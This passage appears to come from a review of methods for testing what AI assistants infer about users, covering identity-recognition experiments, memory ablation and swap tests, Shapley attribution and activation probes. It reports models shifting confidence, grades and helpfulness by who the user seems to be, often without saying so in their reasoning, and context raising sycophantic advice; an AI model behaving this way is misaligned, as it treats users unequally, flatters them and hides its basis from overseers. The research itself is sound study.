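Claude received each identity through Claude Code, as an e-mail address, a folder name and a short memory file. It then did four tasks in which the user's identity should not matter. It chose what to do in ethical dilemmas and stated how confident it was that it would really do it. It estimated its chance of solving difficult exam questions without trying them. It also graded an assistant's responses from 1 to 10 and responded to possibly harmful requests. Every identity got the same items, roughly 100 per task. Claude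 Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three tasks. The results give each identity's average as a difference from the average for ordinary users.

For the famous AI people, the average shifts were small. Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem by 1.5 points, and its grades by 0.11 points out of 10. It reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. It refused outright about as often as before. These averages are statistically solid but too small to notice in a conversation. The twins produced smaller shifts in the same direction, which suggests that the employer accounts for part of the effect and the name for the rest. Fame alone had little effect. In a version of the dilemma task with reasoning switched off, famous people outside AI raised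 Claude's confidence by only 0.24 points.

The effects for a few people were much larger than the averages. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence was 5.0 points lower, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude also reasoned 25 points more often, treated Askell's borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often, and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. It treated borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. Claude reasoned about 51% of the borderline requests from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, against 19% of those from ordinary users. The five people with the largest overall shifts were all safety researchers, as were eight of the top ten. Zhong and colleagues stress that the numbers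 measure a model's reaction to a name, and they found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

The exact e-mail address also mattered. Askell's published address reduced suspicion by 11 points, while one the researchers constructed from the employer's domain reduced it by 3.3. The published address may have been in the training data, so a tester who replaces a real address with a plausible invented one could underestimate how well the model recognises the real address's owner.

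To test whether this was specific to Claude Sonnet, the researchers compared Askell with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary Gmail users on 24 models from six families. This time they identified the user in a plain instruction. Stated confidence was lower for Askell than for the Gmail users in 22 of the 24 models. Grades were lower in 21 models when the response appeared as a quotation and in 22 when it appeared as the model's own earlier turn. After correcting for multiple comparisons, these decreases were significant in 16, 13 and 12 models, respectively, and no model showed a significant increase. The effects were not consistently larger or smaller in newer versions.

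The identities with the largest effects differ between models. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the writer on AI risk Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect and Askell ranked 45th. One of the invented twins, with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked second. Since that person does not exist, the effect probably came from the employer or a chance association with the name, rather than from recognition of an individual. A large shift therefore does not always mean that the model recognises the person.

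In the main experiment, models rarely mentioned who the user was in their reasoning. The researchers had another model check 14,066 trials, chosen from the identities with the largest shifts in either direction, and it found such mentions in 118 (0.84%). Some may have been missed for Sonnet, because only summaries of its reasoning were available. In the comparison across models, Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the user in 30% of its reasoning and GLM-4.6 in 64%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, though Gemini 3.5 Flash, also a recent model, did so in 63%. Reading the reasoning is therefore a poor way to find out whether a current Claude or GPT model has recognised someone.

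The shifts don't seem to need written reasoning either. With reasoning switched off, the famous AI people still had 80–83% of their effect on confidence. Zhong and colleagues contrasted this with the effect of stating the user's job. When the memory file described an invented person as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour, confidence fell by 3.8 points on average, more than twice the average effect of a famous name. Without reasoning, it fell by only 1.7 points. One line in the notes can thus have a larger effect than recognition, which is another reason to read the recorded input first.

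The effects are probably easier to see in this experiment than elsewhere, because the researchers chose models and tasks that had shown a signal in a pilot. Pilot tasks with more objective answers had mostly shown none. The researchers also tried giving the grader detailed marking schemes, and three of the four they wrote with help from AI models closed the gap between famous and ordinary users. Most of the outcomes are the model's statements about itself or a text, so they don't show whether recognition supplies facts about a person's tastes. Claude could recall the achievements of many famous people and still treat most of them like anyone else on these tasks.

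Recognition is an unlikely explanation of apparent knowledge about an ordinary user, but it is worth testing separately for a public figure. For the novelist who dislikes noise, a researcher would keep the notes and the request but replace the name and e-mail address with those of an invented novelist. If the quiet restaurant no longer appears in the answers, the model was probably relying on training data about the real novelist. The notes may also need editing, because a book's title can identify its author.

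### Knowledge in weights trained on one user

A model's knowledge of a famous novelist is stored in weights that all users share, and retrieving it requires a name or some other clue. No such clue is needed with private weights trained on one user's data, as in the OPPU system. Keeping these weights up to date takes resources, and Liu and colleagues note that a lasting representation of this kind may also lose the fine detail in a growing history.

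This arrangement has its own test, which uses an empty context. The researcher removes the notes, past chats, name, account details and personal files, and sends a request that says nothing about the user. The same request goes many times to the model with the private weights and to the shared model without them. The log ratio works here too, with the weights in place of the evidence:

log₂ [ *p*(attribute | request, private weights) / *p*(attribute | request, shared weights only) ]

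A third run should use the private weights of a different user, because training on anyone's messages may change a model in general ways, such as by making its answers shorter or more casual. Suppose the shared model recommends a quiet restaurant 55% of the time and the version trained on this user's messages does so 90% of the time. If a version trained on a stranger's messages stays near 55%, this user's private weights contain something about their taste. If it also reaches 90%, the training process has produced a new general assumption.

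A positive result would show that the knowledge is in the weights, but not how the model arrived at it. The model may, for example, have memorised the sentence "I prefer quiet restaurants" from its training data. The other marks of a user model, such as combining several cues, would still need testing.

It is unclear whether any large assistant trained weights for individual users in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the memory of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as information that reaches the model through its context window. This suggests that they don't use private weights, but doesn't rule them out. Outsiders can't find out by starting a chat with personalisation switched off. If the replies showed no knowledge of the user, the switch might have disabled private weights along with the notes. If they did show some, it might have come from account details that the switch left in place.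 Testing for private weights requires control over which weights the model loads, which in practice only the provider or a researcher running an open model has.

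## Removing, swapping and altering the stored notes

Sending a request without any notes shows the model's general assumptions about users. A researcher can find out what one user's notes add by changing the notes and keeping the model, the request and the rest of the recorded input the same. *Ablation* means removing one component or input and measuring what changes. In a *swap test*, the researcher replaces one user's notes with another's.

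Comparing answers with and without notes is not enough, because notes can change an answer in ways unrelated to the user. For instance, a model might become more agreeable whenever its input is long, and the user could mistake this for familiarity. This would be a *context artifact*, meaning apparent knowledge of a user that comes from what happens to be in the context window, such as a repeated note, copied style, or the length or order of the text.

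### Six versions of the input

| Version | What the input contains besides the request | What the comparison with the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | Nothing about the user | (The starting point: general assumptions) |
| Neutral text | Impersonal text as long as the user's notes | The effect of a longer input |
| Another user's notes | Notes of the same number, length and format about someone else | The effect of having personal notes at all, and of any instruction to use them |
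| The user's notes on other topics | The user's notes, minus those on the topic of the request | What the model can work out about this user from indirect evidence |
| All the user's notes | The full set | What the notes on the topic itself add |
| One fact falsified | The full set with one detail changed | Whether the answer depends on that detail, and how far it moves |

Suppose that out of 100 answers to the question about Friday, the number recommending a quiet restaurant is 55 with no notes, 57 with neutral text, 60 with another user's notes, 75 with the user's notes on other topics and 90 with all of the user's notes (invented figures). Comparing only the first and last figures shows a 35-point increase but not which notes produced it. Five of those points also appear with another user's notes. Fifteen come from the user's notes about the office, the earplugs and the concert, which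 are the best evidence of a user model because none of them mentions restaurants. The last 15 come from a line such as "prefers quiet restaurants", which the model could have copied.

The inputs should all be the same length, so when the researcher removes the notes on restaurants, neutral text can fill the gap. Each version also needs a new conversation. If the researcher deletes a note after the model has read it, the note may still affect the model's answers through the values cached for later text, and checking for that effect requires a different test.

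It is better to swap in notes from several other users, including one known to have the opposite taste, because a single stranger may happen to share the user's taste. If the notes of someone who loves loud bars push the recommendations towards loud bars, the model is using the content of the notes. The researcher should keep the name and account details the same in every version, changing any name in the borrowed notes to match, since a famous name can change the answers by itself.

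Coding assistants are the easiest products to test this way because they keep their notes in ordinary files, which a researcher can swap by copying a folder. With other products, the researcher's best option is to save the notes and send them to the model from their own program.

### The right person or the right topic

In *HEART-Bench*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on invented characters. They designed 11 personalities, ten very high or very low in one of five standard traits and one neutral. A Claude model then wrote 1,000 memories for each, covering ages 6 to 50. Each question describes one of 64 situations, the same for every character, and offers four responses. The model being tested has to choose the one the target character would give. The three wrong options are other characters' responses to the same situation, so common sense about the situation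 doesn't help much.

For the swap test, the researchers gave 16 models 176 questions, with 30 memories per question, and varied only where the memories came from. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Memories supplied | Average of 16 models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right character, right situation | 42.6% | 67.0% | 31.8% |
| Right character, another situation from the same stage of life | 37.1% | 60.8% | 25.6% |
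| Right character, chosen at random | 36.7% | 58.5% | 26.1% |
| Wrong character, right situation | 23.5% | 28.4% | 24.4% |

Every model scored higher with memories of the right character in the wrong situation than with memories of the wrong character in the right situation, by 13.7 points on average. Matching the situation as well added another 5.5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the advantage of matching the character rather than the situation was only two questions out of 176. The researchers report no significance tests for this experiment, so the average is better supported than the claim that every model showed the effect.

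The second and third rows show that memories picked at random from the character's past helped almost as much as memories retrieved for another situation at the same age. This suggests that the models inferred general traits of the character, such as being reserved or careless, and applied them to the question. The design makes this easier than it would be with real people, because one set of trait scores shaped all of a character's memories. A real user's notes about programming may reveal much less about how that person would handle a quarrel with a neighbour.

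The models are unlikely to have produced these results by recognising the characters. The characters do not exist, and besides the memories, the models received only a character's number and occupation. Without memories, the 16 models scored between 24.5% and 29.1% on the full set of 673 questions. The slight excess over 25% may come from the occupations, which the researchers chose to fit most of the personalities. A model might also favour its own family's style, because Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the responses that experts then judged and edited. Without memories, however, no family did better on questions whose correct answer came from its own drafts.

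The wrong character's memories may have lowered accuracy somewhat. The average of 23.5% is below chance and below the 27.1% that the same models averaged without memories, although the 27.1% covers all 673 questions. The wrong options are other characters' responses, so a model that relied on the wrong character's memories would sometimes choose that character's response. However, the prompt states the target character's number, and each memory normally carries the number of the character it belongs to. If the researchers left these labels unchanged, a model could have detected the mismatch and given the memories less weight.

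The models also missed much of what the memories contained. On a set of 150 questions, four psychology students given the same 30 memories per question averaged 80.8%, while the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 64.0%. Gemini did better with a written description of the character's personality and values than with memories of the experiences behind them. On the full benchmark, it scored 64.9% with only the memories, 73.0% with only the description, and 77.7% with both.

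### What remains when the notes are gone

A model can also score surprisingly high after its stored notes are removed. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a system that maintains a profile and a layered memory for a user's "digital twin". They tested the memory on 300 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long, multi-session conversations. When they removed the memory, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.628 to 0.417.

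About two thirds of the score therefore remained without any memory of the conversations, with a range of 65% to 68% across the five models tested. With the no-memory score as the baseline in the skill formula, GPT-5.4's memory closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score.

Several things could account for the remaining 0.417. The wording of a question may reveal part of the answer, and a sensible guess can earn partial credit. LoCoMo has also been public since 2024, so some of its conversations may have been in the training data. Lin and colleagues attribute such answers to the question itself or to generic assumptions, but they did not run the versions with neutral text or another person's conversations, which could have helped separate these explanations. These questions mostly test whether the model can find a fact, so even the part of the score that depends on memory is weak evidence about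 a user model.

The two GPT-5.4 scores are not fully comparable either. The model followed the required answer format 91.3% of the time with memory and 100% without. If badly formatted answers scored zero, the score among valid answers with memory was about 0.69, and the share of it that remained without memory was closer to 61%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max had no formatting failures with or without memory and still fell from 0.641 to 0.429, so formatting doesn't explain the drop.

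The memory in the same experiment includes summaries of past events and a separate layer of general patterns about the user. Removing only the patterns changed GPT-5.4's score from 0.628 to 0.625, and removing only the summaries changed it to 0.630. Someone who only removed one layer at a time might have concluded that the memory was useless.

The likely reason is that the stores overlap. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the overlap is easier to follow. It keeps every exchange in its original wording. When similar exchanges recur, a language model summarizes the events, then rereads the originals and saves facts the summary left out. With GPT-4.1 mini, the whole system scored 81.10 on LoCoMo.

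| Store removed | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original exchanges | 51.88 | 29.22 |
| Saved facts | 70.58 | 10.52 |
| Event summaries | 79.94 | 1.16 |

The original exchanges matter most, partly because anything the user mentioned only once may not be recorded anywhere else. The event summaries seem to add almost nothing because, as Dai and colleagues point out, the saved facts can stand in for them. But the summaries also helped produce those facts by showing the model which details were missing. When the researchers extracted the facts without the summaries, the score fell further, from 79.94 to 74.22, so the summaries' full contribution was nearer to 7 points than to 1. Deleting a store just before the question does not undo its influence on other stores, so measuring that influence requires rebuilding the notes without it.

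### Why removing one note at a time misleads

The same problem arises with individual notes. Suppose note A reads "wears hearing aids" and note B reads "struggles to follow speech in crowds". Let *v* be the assistant's score on requests where hearing matters, and suppose the results are:

*v*(A and B) = 0.80  *v*(A alone) = *v*(B alone) = 0.78  *v*(neither) = 0.50

Removing A while leaving B in place gives A this credit:

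*v*(A and B) − *v*(B alone) = 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02

By symmetry, B also gets 0.02. The two credits add up to 0.04, though removing both notes causes a drop of 0.30. Each note looks unimportant because the other makes up for its removal.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among contributors, avoids this. It adds the notes one by one in every possible order and averages how much each note raises the score when it arrives. With two notes there are only two orders. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.78, a gain of 0.28. If A comes second, it raises the score from 0.78 to 0.80, a gain of 0.02. Its Shapley value is the average:

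φ(A) = ½ × 0.28 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.15

B also gets 0.15, and the two values add up to the full 0.30. For *n* notes, the general formula is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of notes that does not include note *i*, and |S| is the number of notes in the set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the notes in S come before *i*.

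But the Shapley value doesn't show whether two notes help only in combination, which matters for finding a user model. For example, given only "Dana is visiting on Friday" or only "Dana wears hearing aids", the assistant has no reason to look for a quiet restaurant on Friday, but given both, it does.

| | Redundant notes | Notes that work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
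| Score with either one | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Score with neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credit to each by single removal | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Interaction | −0.26 | +0.30 |

Single removal now errs in the other direction and hands out 0.60 in credit for a gain of 0.30. The Shapley value is 0.15 in both columns, so it can't tell a repeated clue from two clues that the model has put together. The last row can:

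interaction = *v*(A and B) − *v*(A alone) − *v*(B alone) + *v*(neither)

A positive interaction means that the notes raise the score by more together than the sum of their separate effects, as the first mark of a user model requires. A negative interaction usually means that the notes are redundant. It can also occur when two unrelated notes each bring the score close to its maximum, so that adding the second can't raise it much further. Researchers should therefore use requests that the model doesn't already answer almost perfectly.

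These calculations need many runs. Thirty notes can form more than a billion sets, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders at random or treat all the notes on one topic as a single note. The answers also vary randomly from run to run. If each score is the share of correct answers in 100 independent runs, the standard error of the difference between 0.80 and 0.78 is about 0.06, three times the difference. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 3,300 runs of each version.

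### Length, position, style and irrelevant notes

Neutral text alone can change how a model treats someone. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, producing an average of about 34,000 tokens of conversation per person. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

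Each model answered under four conditions: with no context, with a student's own conversations, with a short profile distilled from those conversations, and, as a neutral-text control, with unrelated factual and writing conversations of matching length. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of sycophantic answers started at 30% and rose by about 12 percentage points with the students' conversations and by 9 points with the unrelated ones. For Llama 4 Scout, the increases were 25 and 15 points. Much of the increase therefore appeared even when the model had no information about the user.

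The Llama figures warrant caution because long contexts sometimes made that model produce gibberish, so the researchers had to exclude 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the students' own.

The profiles had the largest effects, raising the rate by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4. The full conversations had raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by only 2 points. A profile contains less information than the conversations it came from, so the larger effect can't be due to how much the models knew about the user. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the content. Giving the models the same instruction with an empty or impersonal profile would test this. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, showed no significant change with either the conversations or the profiles.

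A second task in the same study showed an effect that did depend on the user. The students rated, from 1 to 4, how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Adding a student's conversations made no significant difference overall. Ratings rose by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points when the model could infer the student's politics accurately, compared with when it could not. Length alone wouldn't produce that pattern, though students whose politics were easy to infer may have differed in other ways.

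Experiments should control for a note's position. Dai and colleagues point out that models often underuse evidence in the middle of a long input, so a note at the end may have a large effect because of where it is. Researchers can put the same note at the beginning, middle and end, or shuffle all the notes in each run. If the notes are dated, each date should stay with its note when the order changes. An assistant that still follows the last note, even when the date shows that the note is old, is responding to position.

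Style can also be mistaken for knowledge. An assistant that has just read pages of short, joking messages may reply with short jokes, and the user may feel understood. To separate style from content, a researcher can prepare four sets of notes, with the user's facts and another person's facts each written once in the user's style and once in plain third-person prose. If the joking replies appear with both sets in the user's style, the model has copied that style. If the restaurant suggestion appears with both sets of the user's facts, it depends on content.

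Irrelevant notes are harder to deal with because they are real information about the right person. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The system retrieves a note that the user likes music with a strong rhythm, and the model recommends fast tracks. The paper's benchmark, RPEval, pairs everyday requests with preferences and tests whether a model can tell when to ignore the preference, use it as support or let it dominate the answer. When the right choice was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time. The four models did so only 6% to 38% of the time, even though the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied.

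When all three to eight preferences were irrelevant, people made every judgement correctly in 75% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. The results only partly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. On single preferences, accuracy fell from 38% for DeepSeek-V3 to 28% for GPT-4.1 and 12% for GPT-5, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest at 6%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more selective.

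The researchers also examined how such errors arise while the model is writing. When a user asked for gift ideas for a cat, words from irrelevant notes, such as "reunion" and "lively", became more probable, and the answer drifted towards a party. The researchers attribute this to a general tendency to reuse words and style already in the context.

In a removal test, deleting the note about rhythmic music would change the answer, which proves that the note had an effect. But the model may not have inferred what this person would want at bedtime. It helps to add a second request to which the note clearly doesn't apply. A model that has learned when the preference applies should use it for a running playlist and leave it out for a sleep playlist.

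### Questions that no single note answers

The strongest removal tests use questions for which each note alone is of little or no use. PersonaMem, a benchmark introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), includes questions that should have this property. It consists of synthetic conversation histories in which a user's circumstances and preferences change from session to session, and the model must choose the best of four replies to a new message. *PersonaVLM* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 589 questions for histories of 32,000 tokens and 2,728 for histories of 128,000. Some questions only require recalling a fact. Others require following a preference through all its changes or applying knowledge of the user to a new kind of situation. The original study tested 15 models and found that new situations and long histories were especially difficult for them.

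Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QUMem*, designed a memory system for questions of the second kind. It divides the history into episodes that each cover one event or task. From each episode it writes three kinds of notes, for example:

- a fact: the user joined a swimming club
- a preference: the user prefers swimming classes with a supportive atmosphere
- an insight that could apply elsewhere: the user tends to choose low-pressure places to exercise

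When a request arrives, the system identifies what information about the user it needs, searches the notes with several separate queries, and uses all the results together to write a description of the user's current state. An ordinary system searches once for the notes most similar to the request, which can return several old statements of a preference but miss the reason the preference changed.

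The table compares QUMem with Mem0, a widely used memory system that extracts and updates individual facts. Both used Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the scores combine results from histories of three lengths, up to a million tokens. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Type of question | Mem0 | QUMem | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact the user shared | 76.6% | 83.3% | 6.7 |
| Acknowledge the latest preference | 74.4% | 77.1% | 2.7 |
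| Give the reasons for a change | 85.6% | 92.4% | 6.8 |
| Track all changes in a preference | 59.6% | 69.4% | 9.8 |
| Recommend something that fits | 65.8% | 75.7% | 9.9 |
| Apply knowledge to a new situation | 55.9% | 71.3% | 15.4 |
| Suggest new ideas | 38.9% | 46.2% | 7.3 |

The gain was smallest where one recent note could answer the question and largest where the answer had to draw on several notes or carry over to a new situation. This is what one would expect if reading notes together matters. Similarly, removing the steps that run when a request arrives lowered overall accuracy from 61.0% to 54.5% in tests with GPT-4o mini, and the loss grew from 4.4 points for the shortest histories to 7.0 for the longest.

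The number of notes retrieved mattered less. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy was 59.1% when each search returned three notes, 61.0% with five and 60.8% with ten. Three notes may leave out necessary evidence, while ten may include irrelevant notes that lead to wrong answers.

These results still don't show that the answering model combines evidence about the user, because QUMem's earlier steps do much of the combining and give the model a written conclusion. The questions in a category such as "apply knowledge to a new situation" also may not all need several notes.

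To fix both problems, the researcher supplies only the user's own statements and first tests each question with one statement at a time. If no single statement raises the score above the no-notes baseline but all of them together do, the model must be using at least two of them. In the restaurant example, the model would suggest a quiet place about 55 times in 100 when given only the statement about the office, the earplugs or the concert, and clearly more often when given all three. Tests with pairs would then show whether two are enough. The rate should stay near 55 when the statements are replaced with another user's, equal in number and length. If it rises, any three personal notes might produce the change.

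### Falsifying one fact

Deleting a note shows whether the answer depended on it. Changing a fact in the note can also show how much that fact affects the answer compared with the model's other information. The new version should match the old one in length and style and should point to an answer the model would not give by default. For instance, a researcher might change "bought earplugs" to "bought a drum kit". The researcher should also check the other notes, in case one repeats the original fact.

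Bayes' rule gives an idea of what to expect from a model that combines its evidence. Suppose the chance that the user prefers quiet places is 55% without notes, which is odds of 55 to 45, and suppose each of the three clues independently doubles the odds. The results would be:

| Notes | Calculation of the odds | Probability of preferring quiet |
|---|---|---|
| All three clues | 55/45 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 9.8 | 91% |
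| One clue removed | 55/45 × 2 × 2 = 4.9 | 83% |
| One clue reversed, so that it halves the odds | 55/45 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2.4 | 71% |

Reversing a clue moves the log odds twice as far as removing it, but the other two clues keep the probability well above 55%. A model that looked up the most relevant line might instead switch to recommending loud bars because of the drum kit, or keep making the same recommendations because it had never used the line about earplugs. The exact numbers depend on how informative each clue is, and a model that always names the most likely option would recommend somewhere quiet in all three cases. Asking it to rank ten restaurants makes a partial change easier to see.

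If the model has revised its picture of the user, its other answers should change too, such as its choice of hotel room. A false note can also show that the assistant recognizes a user who is a public figure. If the notes describe the novelist as loving crowded bars and the assistant still suggests somewhere quiet, it may be drawing on published interviews.

As a control, the researcher should separately edit a fact that has no bearing on the request, such as the colour of the user's bicycle. The RPEval results show that irrelevant notes can affect answers, so some of the change after any edit may have nothing to do with the edit's meaning. A shift after the drum kit edit counts as a response to the drum kit only if it is clearly larger than the shift after the bicycle edit.

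## Reading the model's beliefs about the user from its activations

Changing the notes shows which parts of the input an answer depends on, but not whether the model turned those notes into a representation of the user before answering. Any such representation must be in the activations, where researchers usually look for it with a probe. This requires recording the model's activations, so nearly all of this work uses open models, and outsiders can't repeat it on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

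### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the age of its users.

1. The researcher picks a fixed set of values, such as child, teenager, adult and older adult.
2. They collect conversations with many users and label each one. The label can be the user's real age group, the one the user states, or the one the model seems to assume.
3. They choose which token's activations to read. The last token is a common choice, because attention can bring information there from the whole conversation.
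4. They choose a layer. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, each with 3,072 numbers per token. Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and keep the best.
5. They fit the probe to some of the conversations.
6. They test it on users whose conversations played no part in the fitting.

With only two values, say "older adult" and "anyone else", the usual probe is a logistic regression:

p(older adult | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

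Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds *b*. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 1.4 gives 80%. With more than two values, each value *k* gets its own weights and constant:

p(*k* | *h*) = exp(*wₖ*·*h* + *bₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*wⱼ*·*h* + *bⱼ*)

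Fitting adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Because the probe only adds up weighted numbers, it can do very little computation of its own. If it predicts the user's age accurately, then either the model has already inferred it or the words of the conversation make it obvious.

The probe must be tested on unseen users, since one with 3,072 weights can sort 600 training conversations perfectly even if the labels are random. All of a user's conversations should go in the same set, either training or test, because a probe trained on one may classify another correctly just from the same hobbies. The researcher should also choose the layer on separate data, as the best score from 28 layers will be high partly by luck.

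### Role-played users and real ones

Much of the later work builds on probes that Yida Chen and colleagues published in 2024. *How High Is 0.6?* summarises their results. The probes read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, using conversations in which a language model played the user. "Reading" probes, which took the activations after an added prompt asking the model about the user, had an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98. "Control" probes, which took them at the end of the user's message, scored 0.91 to 0.96.

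The control probes are better evidence of the model's beliefs about the user, despite their slightly lower scores. The added prompt asks for a guess, so a reading probe may detect a guess that the model would not otherwise have made. Neither set of scores is strong evidence by itself, because the wording of the conversations predicted every attribute almost as well.

The same group extended the work to several open models in *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A probe fitted to synthetic conversations identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy, without any training on Reddit. How good that is depends on the gender balance of the sample. If 70% of the commenters were men (an invented figure), always answering "man" would score 70%, and the probe's skill would be 0.65, meaning it made 65% fewer errors than that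 baseline. The researchers also deleted single words from a user's message and measured how much the probe's prediction changed, to find which words it depended on.

The researchers dropped the non-binary category from their probes after finding that the generated conversations confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. A probe trained on role-played users learns how the role-playing model portrays such people.

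Predicting user traits from real conversations with assistants has proved much harder. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on two collections of such conversations, PRISM and Community Alignment, to predict what participants had reported about themselves. In some of the later layers, the probes did better than both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer. But for Google's Gemma, the macro-F1 score generally stayed below 0.3. This score runs from 0 to 1, falls when probes miss members of a group or wrongly assign people to it, and counts small groups as much as large ones.

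Real users probably reveal less about themselves than a language model instructed to act like a 70-year-old. But the model may also have formed clear beliefs about these users, many of them wrong. A probe trained on the users' true attributes can't distinguish these explanations.

### Stereotypes, names and occupations

To find out what a model infers from stereotypes, researchers have to control what the user states outright. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used templates to build 14,000 conversations with three small open models. In some conversations, the user begins by stating an age, gender, race or economic status, while in others the first message contains no such information. The user then makes six requests for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These items are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated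 with a group, such as miso soup.

The probes learned only from the opening messages, with "no information" as one of the possible labels, so they could not have learned from their training data to associate miso soup with a particular group. The probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% after conversations without stereotypes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

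When the user asked a question like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Less direct requests sometimes revealed the model's belief about the user. For example, when the user had talked about stereotypically Asian things and then asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Gemma's 98.8% may overstate how strongly the model represented the user as Asian, because a direction that separates "I am Asian" from "I am Hispanic" might also respond to miso soup as a topic, regardless of the user's ethnicity. In conversations without stereotypes, the age readings for Llama and Gemma also drifted towards "child", so probes trained on first messages may become unreliable later in a conversation.

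In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) guarded against confusing the user with the topic. In each of their 2,500 training dialogues, a user stated a gender, race and class, and the dialogue also mentioned someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". Another 500 prompts contained no personal information. The researchers translated a quarter of all the prompts into ten other languages so that the probes would not depend on English words.

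They fitted probes to the last token in four open models. At the best layer, the average AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999. For gender, AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, so 0.5 is chance. They then applied the same probes, without refitting, to sentences that mentioned only a name, an occupation or a taste. For the French model Magistral, the AUC was 0.989 for predicting gender from common American first names and 0.984 for predicting race from last names.

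They compared the readings for 50 occupations with American labour statistics. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the probe ordered the occupations exactly as the statistics do.

| Model | Gender reading and share of women | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The readings for tastes resembled human stereotypes. When two sports, foods or vehicles differed clearly in a survey of 398 Americans, GPT-OSS's order matched the respondents' 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% for class, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

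If a probe reads "female" when a user mentions working as a nurse, the model has inferred something the user didn't say, but only by applying a population average to one word. The inference will be wrong for a male nurse. None of these sentences required the model to combine clues, so the results fall far short of showing that a model has learned what a particular person is like.

The readings also don't show whether the information affects the answers. A first name sometimes does affect them. With a first name stored as a note, GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names as for male-sounding ones. But in *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on Llama 3.2 3B could detect both the gender suggested by the name at the end of a message and a writing style associated with men or women, and only the style changed the model's answers. Because a name can be easy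 to detect in the activations and still have no effect, researchers also change the activations and check whether the answers change.

### Choosing what the probe should predict

A male user might ask for advice on designing clothes without mentioning his gender. If the model assumes that he is a woman, a probe trained to detect who users are should output "male", while a probe trained to detect what the model believes should output "female". Only the second output helps predict the assistant's next suggestion.

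A probe trained on users' true attributes can score well by using clues that the model ignores, or badly because the model is mistaken about the user. Such a probe is suitable for measuring how much private information the activations contain. A probe meant to find a user model should instead be trained on the model's revealed beliefs.

To measure it, Choi and colleagues have GPT-4.1-mini pick, from a list of options, what each answer to a follow-up request assumes about the user. If the user asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model suggests a dress, the answer reveals a belief that the user is female. The order of the options can influence the judge, so the researchers repeat the question with the options shuffled and average the results:

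p(*a*) = (1 / *Nm*) Σₙ Σⱼ p(judge picks *a* | answer *n*, option order *j*)

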